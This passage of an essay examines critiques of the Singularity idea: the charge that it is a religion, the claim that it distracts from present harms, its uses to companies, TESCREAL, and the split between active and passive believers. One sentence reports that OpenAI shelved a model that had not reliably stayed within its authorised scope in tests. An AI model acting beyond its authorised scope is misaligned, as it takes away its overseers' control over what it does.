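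After the novelist William Gibson spoke of a "Geek Rapture", a supporter writing as Singularity Utopia (2011) used *Will the “Geek Rapture” Nonsense Ever Stop?* to answer the wider charge that belief in the Singularity is a religion. The supporter compares the critics' reasoning to claiming that a car must be a cheetah because both are fast, and argues that a technological utopia "may be heavenly but it is not heaven", just as a heart transplant may save a life as a miracle would, though surgeons perform it by ordinary means.

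The logic is sound, but the rest of the article weakens the argument. Singularity Utopia promises immortality, free products and human powers greater than God's, and blames criticism on "intellectual poverty". The author wrote for a website called Singularity-2045. A Facebook group with nearly the same name asked its members to message friends or strangers about the Singularity on the first day of every month, at 20:45 or earlier, with the stated aim of making it happen sooner. This does look like a religious practice, but it is evidence about only one small group.

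Yudkowsky gave a more careful reply in his rule that the Singularity is a natural event, meaning one that happens because people make it happen. He used "destiny" for an event that will happen whatever people do. He also distinguished technology, which works by pressing buttons, from magic, which works by chanting spells, and called the Singularity "something really cool that happens when we press a button". He accepted that supporters could have religious motives as long as these didn't affect the engineering.

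The rule separates Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity from the rapture, which people can wait for but can't build. Others who use the word may not follow the rule. Kurzweil told More that stopping technological progress was "essentially impossible", which makes his version closer to what Yudkowsky called destiny.

Whether belief in the Singularity counts as religion depends on the definition. The anthropologist Edward Tylor defined religion in 1871 as belief in spiritual beings, and a superintelligent computer is not one. The theologian Paul Tillich described faith as a person's "ultimate concern", the thing that matters most to them, and for some supporters the Singularity clearly is that. CTNS, a centre for theology and science, quotes the theologian William Grassie, who calls the Singularity movement "a kind of secular religion". He may be right about some of its members, but their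 devotion doesn't make the Singularity impossible, any more than a physicist's devotion to fusion power makes fusion impossible.

### From resemblance to unreliability

The rapture joke suggests an argument that critics rarely spell out:

1. Belief in the Singularity resembles belief in a religious apocalypse.
2. Predictions of religious apocalypses have failed again and again.
3. A belief that resembles many failed beliefs is probably false too.
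4. The Singularity therefore probably won't happen.

The resemblance to religion is strong for Kurzweil's and Moravec's versions and weak for Good's. Apocalyptic predictions also have a clear record of failure. For example, the American preacher William Miller persuaded thousands of people that Christ would return in the 1840s, and they waited for him in vain on 22 October 1844. However, the record could not include a correct prediction that everyone would die, because nobody would be left to write it down.

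Premise 3 is the weak point. A resemblance to earlier failed predictions matters only if it involves whatever made them fail. Miller calculated his date by reading "2,300 days" in the Book of Daniel as 2,300 years. The researchers who estimate returns on AI research may be mistaken, but they don't use that method, so its failure isn't evidence about whether theirs works.

A critic can strengthen the premise by finding an error that both groups make. After 1844, some of Miller's followers decided that the date had been right but the event had taken place in heaven. Kurzweil scored his own predictions far more generously than independent volunteers did. This is a good reason to distrust his judgement of his own record, but it doesn't show that an intelligence explosion is impossible.

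The resemblance can also justify caution without refuting the idea. Suppose that only one in 200 predictions of a total transformation of the world comes true. Before any other evidence, the odds on a new one are 1 to 199. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if the prediction is true than if it is false would raise the odds to 100 to 199, a probability of about one third. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a poor record can justify demanding strong evidence without making such evidence worthless. A member of the Extropians' mailing list argued along similar lines in *RE: The end of Apocalypses?*. He admitted that the Singularity had many qualities of a classic apocalypse and that all believers say theirs is the true one, then added, "But we probably really are right." Supporting that claim requires evidence beyond the comparison with other apocalypses.

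### Nuclear war as a test

Nuclear war also resembles an apocalypse. It could destroy the existing world in a day, with fire from the sky and a few survivors in shelters. In *On our way to the technorapture*, Williams (1999) recalls that a mysteriously empty America was a familiar setting in science fiction of the 1950s and 1960s, when fear of nuclear war was at its height. The evangelical writer Hal Lindsey linked biblical prophecies to a coming nuclear war in his 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth*.

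If premise 3 were true in general, these similarities would show that nuclear war is probably not a real danger. But governments own roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, and the United States destroyed two cities with nuclear weapons in 1945. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. People can therefore see an apocalyptic pattern in a real danger, so the argument from resemblance fails as a general rule.

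Nuclear war resembles the disasters in end-times belief but offers no paradise afterwards. Comparing the Singularity to it is therefore a better answer to people who dismiss warnings about AI than to people who doubt Kurzweil's promise of immortality. The comparison is also imperfect because nuclear weapons exist and physicists understand how they work, while nobody has yet observed a machine that keeps improving itself without human help.

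The philosopher Diane Proudfoot used the comparison with religion more precisely in *Software Immortals* (2012), which examined the promise that people can survive death as software. Suppose a computer runs a perfect copy of your mind after you die. The copy remembers your life and believes it is you, but a second computer could run another copy, and two beings can't both be the same person as you. Philosophers of religion have long discussed a similar problem about resurrection. If God creates an exact replica of a dead person, it is unclear why the replica is that person and not someone like them.

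Supporters can answer that survival requires only the right pattern of memories and character, or that replacing brain cells gradually would avoid the problem. Philosophers still disagree about both answers. Proudfoot's objection is stronger than the rapture joke because it identifies a specific problem that the religious and technological promises share. It counts against the hope of personal immortality but not against the intelligence explosion, which could happen even if nobody survived as software.

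### Religious language since 2025

Scholars have continued to study the religious side of AI. The Immanent Frame's *Digital intervention* argues that critical research on AI needs the study of religion, and Coeckelbergh's *Artificial Religion* connects ideas about superintelligence to stories as old as Greek myths. Such work can explain why people describe AI as a saviour or a demon, but it can't predict how capable the next system will be.

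In *Antiqua et Nova*, a January 2025 document on AI, the Vatican warned that people might turn to AI in search of meaning, and said that replacing God with something humans had made was idolatry. The warning is about how people treat AI, so it would apply even to a chatbot with no prospect of becoming superintelligent.

Believers in technology now also use religious language against their opponents. The investor Peter Thiel, a Christian, gave a series of private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025 on the Antichrist, the final enemy of Christ. According to press reports based on recordings, he said that the Antichrist of this century would be someone who wanted to stop all science, and named Yudkowsky as an example. Thiel was once the main financial backer of Yudkowsky's institute.

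## Does the idea distract people or serve its promoters?

Some critics worry more about how talk of the Singularity affects people now than about whether it will happen. They say this talk draws attention from harm AI already causes, makes money for companies and investors, or teaches people to see themselves as obsolete. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, a survey can show whether people worry less about biased software after reading about superintelligence, but not who profits. All three claims could be true even if the Singularity were coming.

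### Lanier's half a manifesto

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made the charge about obsolescence in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He was attacking a set of beliefs that he found among his own friends and colleagues and called "cybernetic totalism". "Cybernetic" here refers to systems of information and feedback, such as a thermostat. He listed six beliefs:

1. Patterns of information are the best way to understand reality.
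2. People are nothing more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or doesn't matter.
4. Darwin's theory, or something like it, also explains all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size.
6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science. Soon, perhaps around 2020, computers will change the world so much that being human becomes impossible or unrecognisable.

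The sixth belief is a version of the Singularity, and Lanier thought it followed from the others. He feared that people who accept such beliefs lower their standards for human beings. He pointed out that when a computer passes Turing's test, the human might have become more like a computer, rather than the computer more like a human, as Turing assumed. Lanier wrote that "we make ourselves stupid in order to make the computer software seem smart", and gave the example of Americans who borrow money they don't need because doing so raises the credit ratings that simple programs calculate for them.

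Lanier gave little evidence that belief in AI makes people change their behavior to suit programs. People do this with credit-rating programs because lenders use the ratings, and a borrower who thinks the program is stupid has the same reason to do it. Lanier's complaint fits software designers better. He argued that engineers who believe in AI tolerate bad programs now because they hope for brilliant ones later, and he blamed the belief for the features in Microsoft Word that guess what a user meant to type.

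Kurzweil would deny that he considers people obsolete. *Machines of Loving Grace*, the chapter about him in Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, quotes his promise that enhanced people will be funnier, sexier and better at music. But that promise does suggest that people today need improving.

Lanier had a better argument about why the beliefs spread. He wrote that the beliefs get "a free ride" on powerful technologies, because many of the people who build those technologies are believers. Someone impressed by the machines may then trust the builders' philosophy too. But a working machine is evidence only for the ideas its builders needed to make it work. Jack Parsons, a founder of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, followed the occultist Aleister Crowley, and his successful rockets were not evidence for Crowley's magic. Faster chips likewise are not evidence that people are only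 patterns of information. Believers do deserve credit for risky predictions that come true, and some correctly predicted that more computing power would produce more capable language models.

In the conclusion of *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier accused the believers of "historical predestination", the doctrine that history must follow a fixed course. He also expected huge and sudden technological changes, but thought individual people would be responsible for them. He called treating technology as autonomous "the ultimate self-fulfilling prophecy", and saw no difference between machine autonomy and people giving up their responsibility. The charge of predestination is fair against Kurzweil, who thought stopping technological progress was practically impossible. It doesn't apply to Max More, who thought his surge might not happen.

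Lanier also objected that software doesn't improve as fast as hardware. Ten years earlier, his laptop had taken about an hour to index its files. His new, much faster laptop took all night, partly because hard disk capacity had grown faster than the computer's ability to read it. Large programs also broke easily and were hard to change. If hardware kept improving while software stayed mediocre, he expected almost everyone to end up maintaining computers on "a planet of helpdesks".

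This objection now looks weak as a case against AI. Lanier saw no sign that people could write software able to design its own successors. Engineers have since avoided part of the problem by training neural networks, and the resulting models can write working programs.

### Kurzweil's reply

In *One Half an Argument*, published on Edge, Kurzweil replied that Lanier had misrepresented his views and that many of Lanier's arguments were just anecdotes and engineering frustrations. He agreed with Lanier about the third belief because he thought consciousness was real and important, even though no instrument could detect it.

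Kurzweil also said that Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", his colleague Lucas Hendrich's phrase for experts so absorbed in current difficulties that they can't see where their field is going. His main example was the human genome. According to Kurzweil, biochemists in 1985 had just spent a year sequencing one ten-thousandth of it, so they doubted a plan to finish in 15 years. At a constant pace, the work would have taken 10,000 years. But if the amount sequenced each year doubles (1, 2, 4 and so on), the total after n years is 2^n − 1 ten-thousandths, which passes 10,000 during the fourteenth year.

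The Human Genome Project is a good example, since it began in 1990 and was declared complete in 2003. It only partly answers Lanier's technical objection, because sequencing is a well-defined task that machines can repeat billions of times, whereas he was describing programs that become harder to manage as they grow. It supports his point about responsibility, since scientists sequenced the genome because governments decided to pay for it.

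### Dennett on giving machines too much authority

Lanier counted the philosopher Daniel Dennett among the cybernetic totalists. Fifteen years later, in the essay that compared the Singularity to an urban legend, Dennett expressed a similar worry about responsibility. He thought people were handing control of civilisation to machines that can't think, and that they hardly noticed because each step made sense, such as using a calculator for long sums and then letting a satellite navigation system read the map. If a program becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have a moral duty to use it, and a doctor who overrules it will risk a malpractice suit.

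Dennett saw nothing wrong with this as long as people remembered the machines' limits and kept their own skills. People tend to credit any helpful program with more understanding than it has, and without their own skills they would be helpless when the machines failed. He concluded that the real danger was machines "basically clueless in almost all regards" that people trusted far beyond their competence, rather than machines more intelligent than people.

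That description no longer fits the best AI systems. By 2026 they could write complex programs and help mathematicians with proofs. Philosophers still disagree about whether such systems understand anything, but the practical danger depends more on how often and where they make mistakes. Progress was also uneven. Dennett thought medical diagnosis might be the best use of IBM's Watson, but Watson disappointed many doctors, and IBM sold much of its health business in 2022.

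Dennett's two conditions are still useful. Since 2023, judges in several countries have punished lawyers who cited court cases that a chatbot had made up. These lawyers trusted a fluent system with a task it could not do reliably, as he feared people would.

There is also some evidence that using AI may weaken people's skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to look for bowel growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28 percent of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in only 22 percent of those they did without it afterwards. The researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop, but it is large enough to take seriously.

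Dennett was too quick to dismiss the opposite danger, that capable machines will exceed the authority people give them. His advice to remember a machine's limits doesn't help much with that danger. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving a planned release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract people?

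Dennett's complaint that alarm about superintelligence distracts people from nearer dangers became common after the release of ChatGPT. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

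Participants in three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how serious it would be.

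The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. The one sign of distraction appeared in May, when people who had read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they had tested, this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be chance. Participants in June also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

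Hoes probably did not want to protect warnings about extinction, since she called such threats "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomes the result but objects to that description.

The experiments are strong evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. However, they measured opinions shortly after a single reading, not the effect of years of news coverage. They also tested only the frightening side of the idea, so they don't show whether a promise that superintelligence will soon cure every disease makes people care less about today's hospitals.

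The experiments also didn't measure what institutions do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, notes that questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open. It also reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Suppose a regulator has ten AI specialists and moves three of them from discrimination complaints to extinction risks. The complaints will then take longer to handle, however much the public cares about them. If the government hires three more specialists for extinction risks instead, the complaints will take no longer than before. To test the charge of distraction properly, researchers would have to compare budgets, staff and laws over time and estimate what would have happened without the warnings.

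In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of distraction in politics and found few. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes, but vetoed one about catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues grant that some measures compete, since someone worried about extinction might consider removing offensive material from training data a waste of effort. They still judged the charge of distraction "largely unsupported".

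Their examples show that politicians can deal with both kinds of risk, but a few examples don't show how much attention each received. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, so readers may want to check whether the paper leaves out cases that point the other way.

Warnings of extinction may be too weak to distract most people. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who mostly work for campaigning and communications groups, argue that such warnings have failed to produce lasting public action. They think people avoid the subject of death and find it hard to imagine exponential growth. Concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. If they are right, the charge of distraction applies more plausibly to officials and donors, who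 can move money and staff, than to the general public.

### TESCREAL and *More Everything Forever*

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres connect the charge of distraction with a broader one about power. They invented the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements or beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists, whose views are close to extropianism, hope to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Rationalism here means the community around Yudkowsky that tries to improve people's reasoning. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future.

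Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas motivate much of the effort to build AGI and that they descend from the twentieth-century eugenics movement, which wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, racist and other discriminatory attitudes have survived in the movement to build AGI, and companies talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to avoid responsibility for systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. Jaiswal (2025), in a summary of their 2024 paper also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, adds that Gebru and Torres don't think everyone who builds AGI holds these views.

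They also argue in their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, that engineers can test a system with a specific use against the demands of that use, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. This point doesn't depend on one's view of eugenics. A company can check whether a translation program translates correctly, but it can't list everything that people will ask a general system to do. Developers can still test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, but passing those tests doesn't prove that the system is safe in other uses.

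The argument from eugenics is weaker. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use every day to study racial discrimination. An idea's history is a reason to look for old prejudices in how people use it, but critics still have to show that those prejudices are present.

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan agrees that the label reveals assumptions outsiders can miss. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen wants to speed it up, but both expect AI to shape the future and think human minds have no special status. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but would both strike a medieval peasant as believers in elections and free speech.

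Brennan objects that Torres too often treats these groups as a single ideology. An effective altruist may fear AI without wanting to live forever or settle space. Torres also treats philosophers' thought experiments as if they were plans. For example, Yudkowsky argued that torturing one person would be better than letting an unimaginably large number of people each get a speck of dust in the eye, a choice nobody is in a position to make. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because whether people worry more about AI than about climate change depends on whether they expect AI to threaten human survival within thirty years. The objection is convincing, though Brennan published it in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism.

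Becker, a science journalist trained in physics, attacks many of the same people in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He argues that technology billionaires use dreams of superintelligence, immortality and space colonies to gain control over humanity's future. He thinks today's greatest problems are social, so more energy or intelligence is unlikely to solve them. Some of his evidence is hard to dispute. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports Kurzweil's 2009 claim that technology would restore him to a biological age of forty by 2024. In 2024, aged 76, he instead promised that from 2029 medicine would add more than a year to a careful person's life expectancy every year.

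In *The penalty of Adams*, a hostile review of Becker's book, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2026) accuses Becker of contradicting himself by calling superintelligence an impossible fantasy while demanding strict rules to stop companies from building it. Becker can hold both views consistently if the rules have another purpose, such as preventing the great harm companies can do while pursuing something impossible. The blood-testing company Theranos never built the machine it promised, yet regulators had good reason to step in because patients were receiving false results.

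Ćirković's reply to Becker's distinction between social and technological problems is better. He borrows the novelist Ursula Le Guin's broad definition of technology as "the active human interface with the material world". A vaccination programme, for example, needs both a vaccine and a way to persuade people to take it. Much of the rest of the review is abuse. Ćirković calls the book "propaganda" and mocks Becker for saying that he doesn't know what should replace the dream of an immortal future in space, which is a reasonable thing to admit in a book about the future.

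### What companies gain and lose

A company that says superintelligence is near may attract investors, talented staff and the attention of governments. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* presents much of this talk as marketing. It cites an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft that defined AGI in financial rather than scientific terms, as AI that can make $100 billion in profits.

Two examples from 2026 fit the charge. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, so the companies that signed it in September could present themselves as responsible without accepting legally enforceable rules. A Business Times opinion piece later mocked the link between fear and finance with the headline "The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares".

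Neither example shows that talk of superintelligence caused the benefit. Swoboda and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the investment boom, that ChatGPT impressed people and so increased both funding and worry. They also note that companies usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco and energy companies did.

Warnings can be expensive for the companies that issue them. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI also lost whatever revenue it would have earned from the release it shelved in September. A company that only wanted publicity could promise cures for cancer without warning that people might lose control of AI.

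Some critics reply that large companies welcome regulation because it hurts smaller rivals more. If following a law costs $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a company with $50 million spends 20%. This can happen, but it is a poor explanation of SB 53, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

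People with something to sell may exaggerate or leave out bad news, so a speaker's interest is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't prove the claim false. In 2020 Pfizer stood to earn billions of dollars if its Covid-19 vaccine worked. Regulators rightly demanded the trial data, which showed that the vaccine worked. Tobacco companies had just as strong an interest in denying that smoking causes cancer, and their denials were false.

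The same rule should apply to claims about AI. An outside measurement, such as METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress, is better evidence of whether a company's systems have begun to improve themselves than the company's own announcement. A company's admission that its model failed a safety test is easier to believe because it is bad for business.

Critics have interests too. Becker dismisses some of his opponents as the "kept futurists" of Silicon Valley, and Ćirković answers that Becker himself had a grant from a billionaire's foundation. Even if both are right about the funding, it isn't evidence of whether superintelligence is possible.

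## Supporters who act and believers who wait

Lanier accused believers in the Singularity of giving up their responsibility for the future. Some supporters had the same worry about fellow supporters, and from 2000 onwards they distinguished between working for a good outcome and waiting for one. The distinction is hard to apply to particular people, and there is little evidence of how many believers just wait.

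### Yudkowsky's test

Under the definition in Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* (published in January 2000 and revised in April 2001), a Singularitarian had to think that creating greater-than-human intelligence was desirable and also had to work towards it.

He treated action as a matter of degree. People who help when a chance comes along count as 25 percent active, people who look for chances as 50 percent, and people who make plans and create chances as 80 percent. He meant these numbers, which aren't measurements, to reflect the will and dedication that usually lead to such behaviour, since talent and circumstances limit what anyone can do.

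Motives mattered much less to Yudkowsky. A supporter could be curious, selfish or religious, and could expect anything from the end of poverty to godlike powers for everyone. He thought people with such different expectations should still divide their efforts in about the same way. He also thought the last Singularitarian would carry on if all the others died in "a tragic trucking accident".

Yudkowsky wanted people to act because he expected someone to create either a superintelligence or a superweapon sooner or later, and he thought humanity's best chance was to create the superintelligence first. The superweapon, he thought, would most likely come from nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. He believed that if humanity survived for another thousand years, someone would build a superintelligence whatever safeguards existed. His position shows that a person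 can regard a technology as almost inevitable and still have a reason to act, because the order of events may matter a great deal.

### More's warning and Kurzweil's agreement

In 2002, Max More gave the name Passive Singularitarians to people who wait for the Singularity. He feared that "otherwise rational people" would treat it as a form of salvation and feel no responsibility for the future. As evidence, according to More and Kurzweil, he already saw "a distressing number" of people who hoped for enormously long lives but apparently didn't exercise or eat well, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they died. More himself had tried to extend his life expectancy since his early teens.

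He thought the idea of the Singularity attracted people inclined to this attitude but didn't require it. He saw one benefit in the idea, that it might replace much more unreasonable beliefs.

Kurzweil replied that he shared More's "antipathy toward passive singularitarianism", because technology could go badly wrong on the way to the Singularity. He also claimed in that reply that two world wars and the Cold War had not made "the slightest dent" in the pace of the underlying trends. These statements are compatible because people who can't stop a technology may still be able to make it less dangerous. But people have less to do in Kurzweil's view than in More's. More thought the transition might fail without hard work. A reader who remembers only Kurzweil's charts could easily conclude that other people's work will be enough.

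More and Yudkowsky also criticised different failings. Someone who runs every morning to live until 2045 is following More's advice about health, but is doing nothing to bring about the Singularity or improve it.

The sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* made fun of such a person in September 2010. The physicist Sheldon Cooper calculates that he will die too early to move his mind into a machine, so he replaces his weekly pizza with Brussels sprouts and takes up jogging, but he leaves the invention of the machine to others. Weird Things' *the singularity makes it to prime time tv. sort of* (2010) reports that the Singularity Institute celebrated the attention, although the programme had turned the institute's vision into a punchline.

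### Anissimov, Cascio and Thiel

Michael Anissimov, the Singularity Institute's media director, lost patience with such believers soon afterwards. *singularitarian rebukes the nerd rapture crowd*, a post on the blog Weird Things, describes his reply to an article by a very optimistic transhumanist. He told readers to exercise and, if they liked, to sign up for cryonics (the freezing of dead bodies in the hope that future doctors can revive them). He said it was unrealistic to rely on technology almost worshipfully until people could build machines that repair the body molecule by molecule. The blog often mocked his movement, but it called most of this sound advice.

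On the website of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with dangers to humanity's survival, Anissimov also argued that people who want to live forever should concentrate on preventing human extinction rather than on paying for research into ageing, because there is already strong economic demand for longer lives but very little for reducing a risk that everyone shares. He called the result a "loafer problem", in which everyone expects someone else to do the work.

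The New Atlantis reported another appeal, in which he asked readers to give at least 5 percent of their income or to find a job through a network for reducing such risks. One commenter compared him to Harold Camping, an American radio preacher who predicted the rapture for 21 May 2011. The magazine, a frequent critic of transhumanism, replied that people might as well back their stated beliefs with money.

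The comparison with Camping shows that spending money isn't enough to make a believer active in Yudkowsky's sense. Some of Camping's followers spent their savings on advertisements to warn people of the date of the rapture, but they didn't think anything they did could change it. Anissimov, by contrast, was asking for money to change what would happen.

In 2007 the futurist Jamais Cascio applied the complaint to public policy, objecting to people who treated the Singularity as a substitute for dealing with climate change. He did not oppose technology. According to Singularity Weblog's *Jamais Cascio on Singularity 1 on 1*, he had worked as a scenario planner and co-founded WorldChanging, a website about ways to build a "bright green" future. In 2009 he published a book on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to limit warming.

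Climate change is a more serious example than More's. A man who neglects his health because he expects a cure for ageing mainly harms himself. But if a government delays emissions cuts because it expects a superintelligence to solve the problem, other people suffer when the superintelligence comes late or not at all. Some damage occurs even if it comes on time, because the climate keeps warming in the meantime.

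The investor Peter Thiel made the best-known version of the complaint. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, from Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him to imagine waking from a long nap and to say which number he would use to judge whether the long slowdown in innovation had ended. Thiel rejected the question because he thought the slowdown would end only if people ended it. He mentioned Kurzweil's book as an example of the wrong attitude, the belief that people can simply "eat popcorn, and watch the movie of the future unfold".

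Thiel was an insider who helped fund Yudkowsky's institute and gave the party that launched the second Singularity Summit, which Reason's *'Technology Is at the Center'* describes. His criticism is unfair to Kurzweil himself, who has spent his career building machines. But Thiel is right about a weakness in Kurzweil's presentation, because a chart that runs smoothly to 2045 doesn't show how much work people have to do to keep the curve rising.

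### Four questions

These complaints are easier to compare if we ask four questions about each person: whether they think the Singularity is possible, whether they think it would be good, whether they think their own conduct affects the outcome, and whether they act accordingly.

| Person | Possible? | Good? | Does their own conduct matter? | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active supporter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Works for it |
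| Passive Singularitarian | Yes, and expects it | Yes | No | Waits |
| Investor who only wants profit | Yes | Doesn't need to decide | Only to their own returns | Buys what should rise in value |
| Willing supporter with nothing to do | Yes | Yes | It would if they found a useful task | Looks for one |
| Free rider | Yes | Yes | A little, but others will do enough | Leaves it to others |
| Opponent | Yes | No | Yes | Tries to prevent it |

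A passive Singularitarian counts on the Singularity happening. Many people think it could happen one day but don't expect it, so they aren't waiting for it any more than most people are waiting for contact with aliens.

Whether the Singularity would be good also needs more than a yes-or-no answer. dw2's *Disbelieve?* (2024), a post by the futurist David Wood, lists six possible responses to a future in which machines do most work better than people: disbelieve, accept, resist, steer, simplify or enhance. "Resist" fits the opponent, and "accept" could describe the passive believer. A person who wants to steer may think the Singularity would be wonderful if people prepared for it and terrible if they didn't. That person has the strongest reason to care about the third question.

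### An investor who expects to profit

Axios' *How to invest in the singularity* (2017) describes a talk Thiel gave shortly before the financial crash of 2008. He argued that a Singularity would probably make one company or team "worth more than everything else put together", so the only way to bet on it was to invest in that company, or in something that would rise in value with it, such as property in San Francisco.

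Someone who buys new shares from an AI company gives it money for computers and researchers, while someone who buys a house in San Francisco may become just as rich but does nothing for AI. Buying existing AI shares may also have no effect, since the money goes to the previous owner, although strong demand makes it easier for the company to sell new shares later.

In an example from Yudkowsky's principles, Alice has money, Bob has a plan and Carol has the skill to carry it out. Alice gives Bob a million dollars, and he hires Carol. In Yudkowsky's view, each of them is using the others to reach a goal they all share, so Alice isn't doing Bob a favour and Carol isn't really his employee. Bob could do the same work with money from an investor who only wanted profit, but that investor would leave if a chain of restaurants offered a better return, while Alice would stay.

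Yudkowsky also required supporters to count each other's success as their own, so anyone who regarded a Singularity as a failure because someone else had created it was not a Singularitarian. That excludes many shareholders, who lose money if a rival creates it first. An investor may therefore do more to bring about the Singularity than most Singularitarians do, and still not be one by his definition. The purchaser of the house is closer to More's passive believer, but makes money by waiting.

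### A supporter who finds nothing to do

Yudkowsky admitted that many supporters were less active than they wanted to be, and that for now their activism might consist "simply of waiting for something to do". Not everyone has the time and talent to create opportunities. He asked only that supporters be willing to act, and hoped that his new institute would soon give people more to do.

This concession is fair but leaves a large gap in the definition, because anyone can claim to have the will without doing anything. Asking what the person has done to find a task helps to fill that gap. A nurse who knows no computer science might read about AI policy, answer a public consultation or decide that her spare money would do more good elsewhere. If she has looked and found nothing, it is reasonable for her to wait, but someone who never looked is passive even if there was nothing useful to find.

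There may also be good reasons to work on something else. In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains why he hadn't chosen to spend his life worrying about the Singularity. His main reason was that scientists couldn't yet answer much easier questions that had to be settled first. He gave the same reason for not directly attacking P versus NP, the famous problem of whether computers can quickly solve every puzzle whose solution they can quickly check, even though he studies the limits of computation.

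Aaronson had thought about where his work could be useful and wasn't counting on a rescue, so he was not a passive believer. In 2022 he took leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. His decisions show why it's a mistake to classify people permanently, since someone with no useful task in one decade can have an important one in the next.

### A free rider

Anissimov's loafer problem is a free-rider problem, in which someone enjoys a benefit that others pay for. Suppose 10,000 supporters each give $100 to a project that reduces the danger of AI, for a total of $1 million. If one of them keeps their $100, the project still has $999,900, and that person gets practically the same protection as everyone else. But if all of them reason this way, the project gets nothing.

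The free rider behaves like a passive Singularitarian but has a different belief. A passive Singularitarian thinks the outcome is settled, so evidence that the project needs money should not change what they do. A free rider knows that someone has to pay, and might do so if everyone else did too. More's description, "an inevitable result of the work of others", covers both. The passive Singularitarian needs an argument that the future is open, while the free rider needs an arrangement that makes people pay their share, such as a tax or a pledge that takes effect only when enough others have signed.

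### A believer who works to prevent it

Opponents can be as active as any supporter. Active opponents believe that people could create superintelligence and that the result would be terrible, so they try to stop it. They aren't Singularitarians in Yudkowsky's sense, because they reject the aim. Whether someone is active or passive is therefore a separate question from whether they support or oppose the Singularity. An opponent can also be passive, for example by expecting AI to kill everyone and seeing no point in resisting.

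Yudkowsky has been active on both sides. In 2001 he opposed banning even nanotechnology, although he expected the technology to cause a short global war. He feared that if AI enthusiasts tried to suppress nanotechnology, nanotechnology enthusiasts would try to suppress AI. He also thought a ban in democracies would leave the work to terrorists and rogue states, and that laws against one technology would spread to others. He wrote that suppressing technologies was "like trying to steer a car by shooting out the tires". He made an exception for stopping the spread of dangerous weapons that already existed.

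By 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky was calling for an international ban on the development of superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares, he argued that anyone who built it with present methods would cause human extinction. He had changed his mind about what would happen if people hurried, but he still thought their actions would affect the outcome.

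### How common are people who wait?

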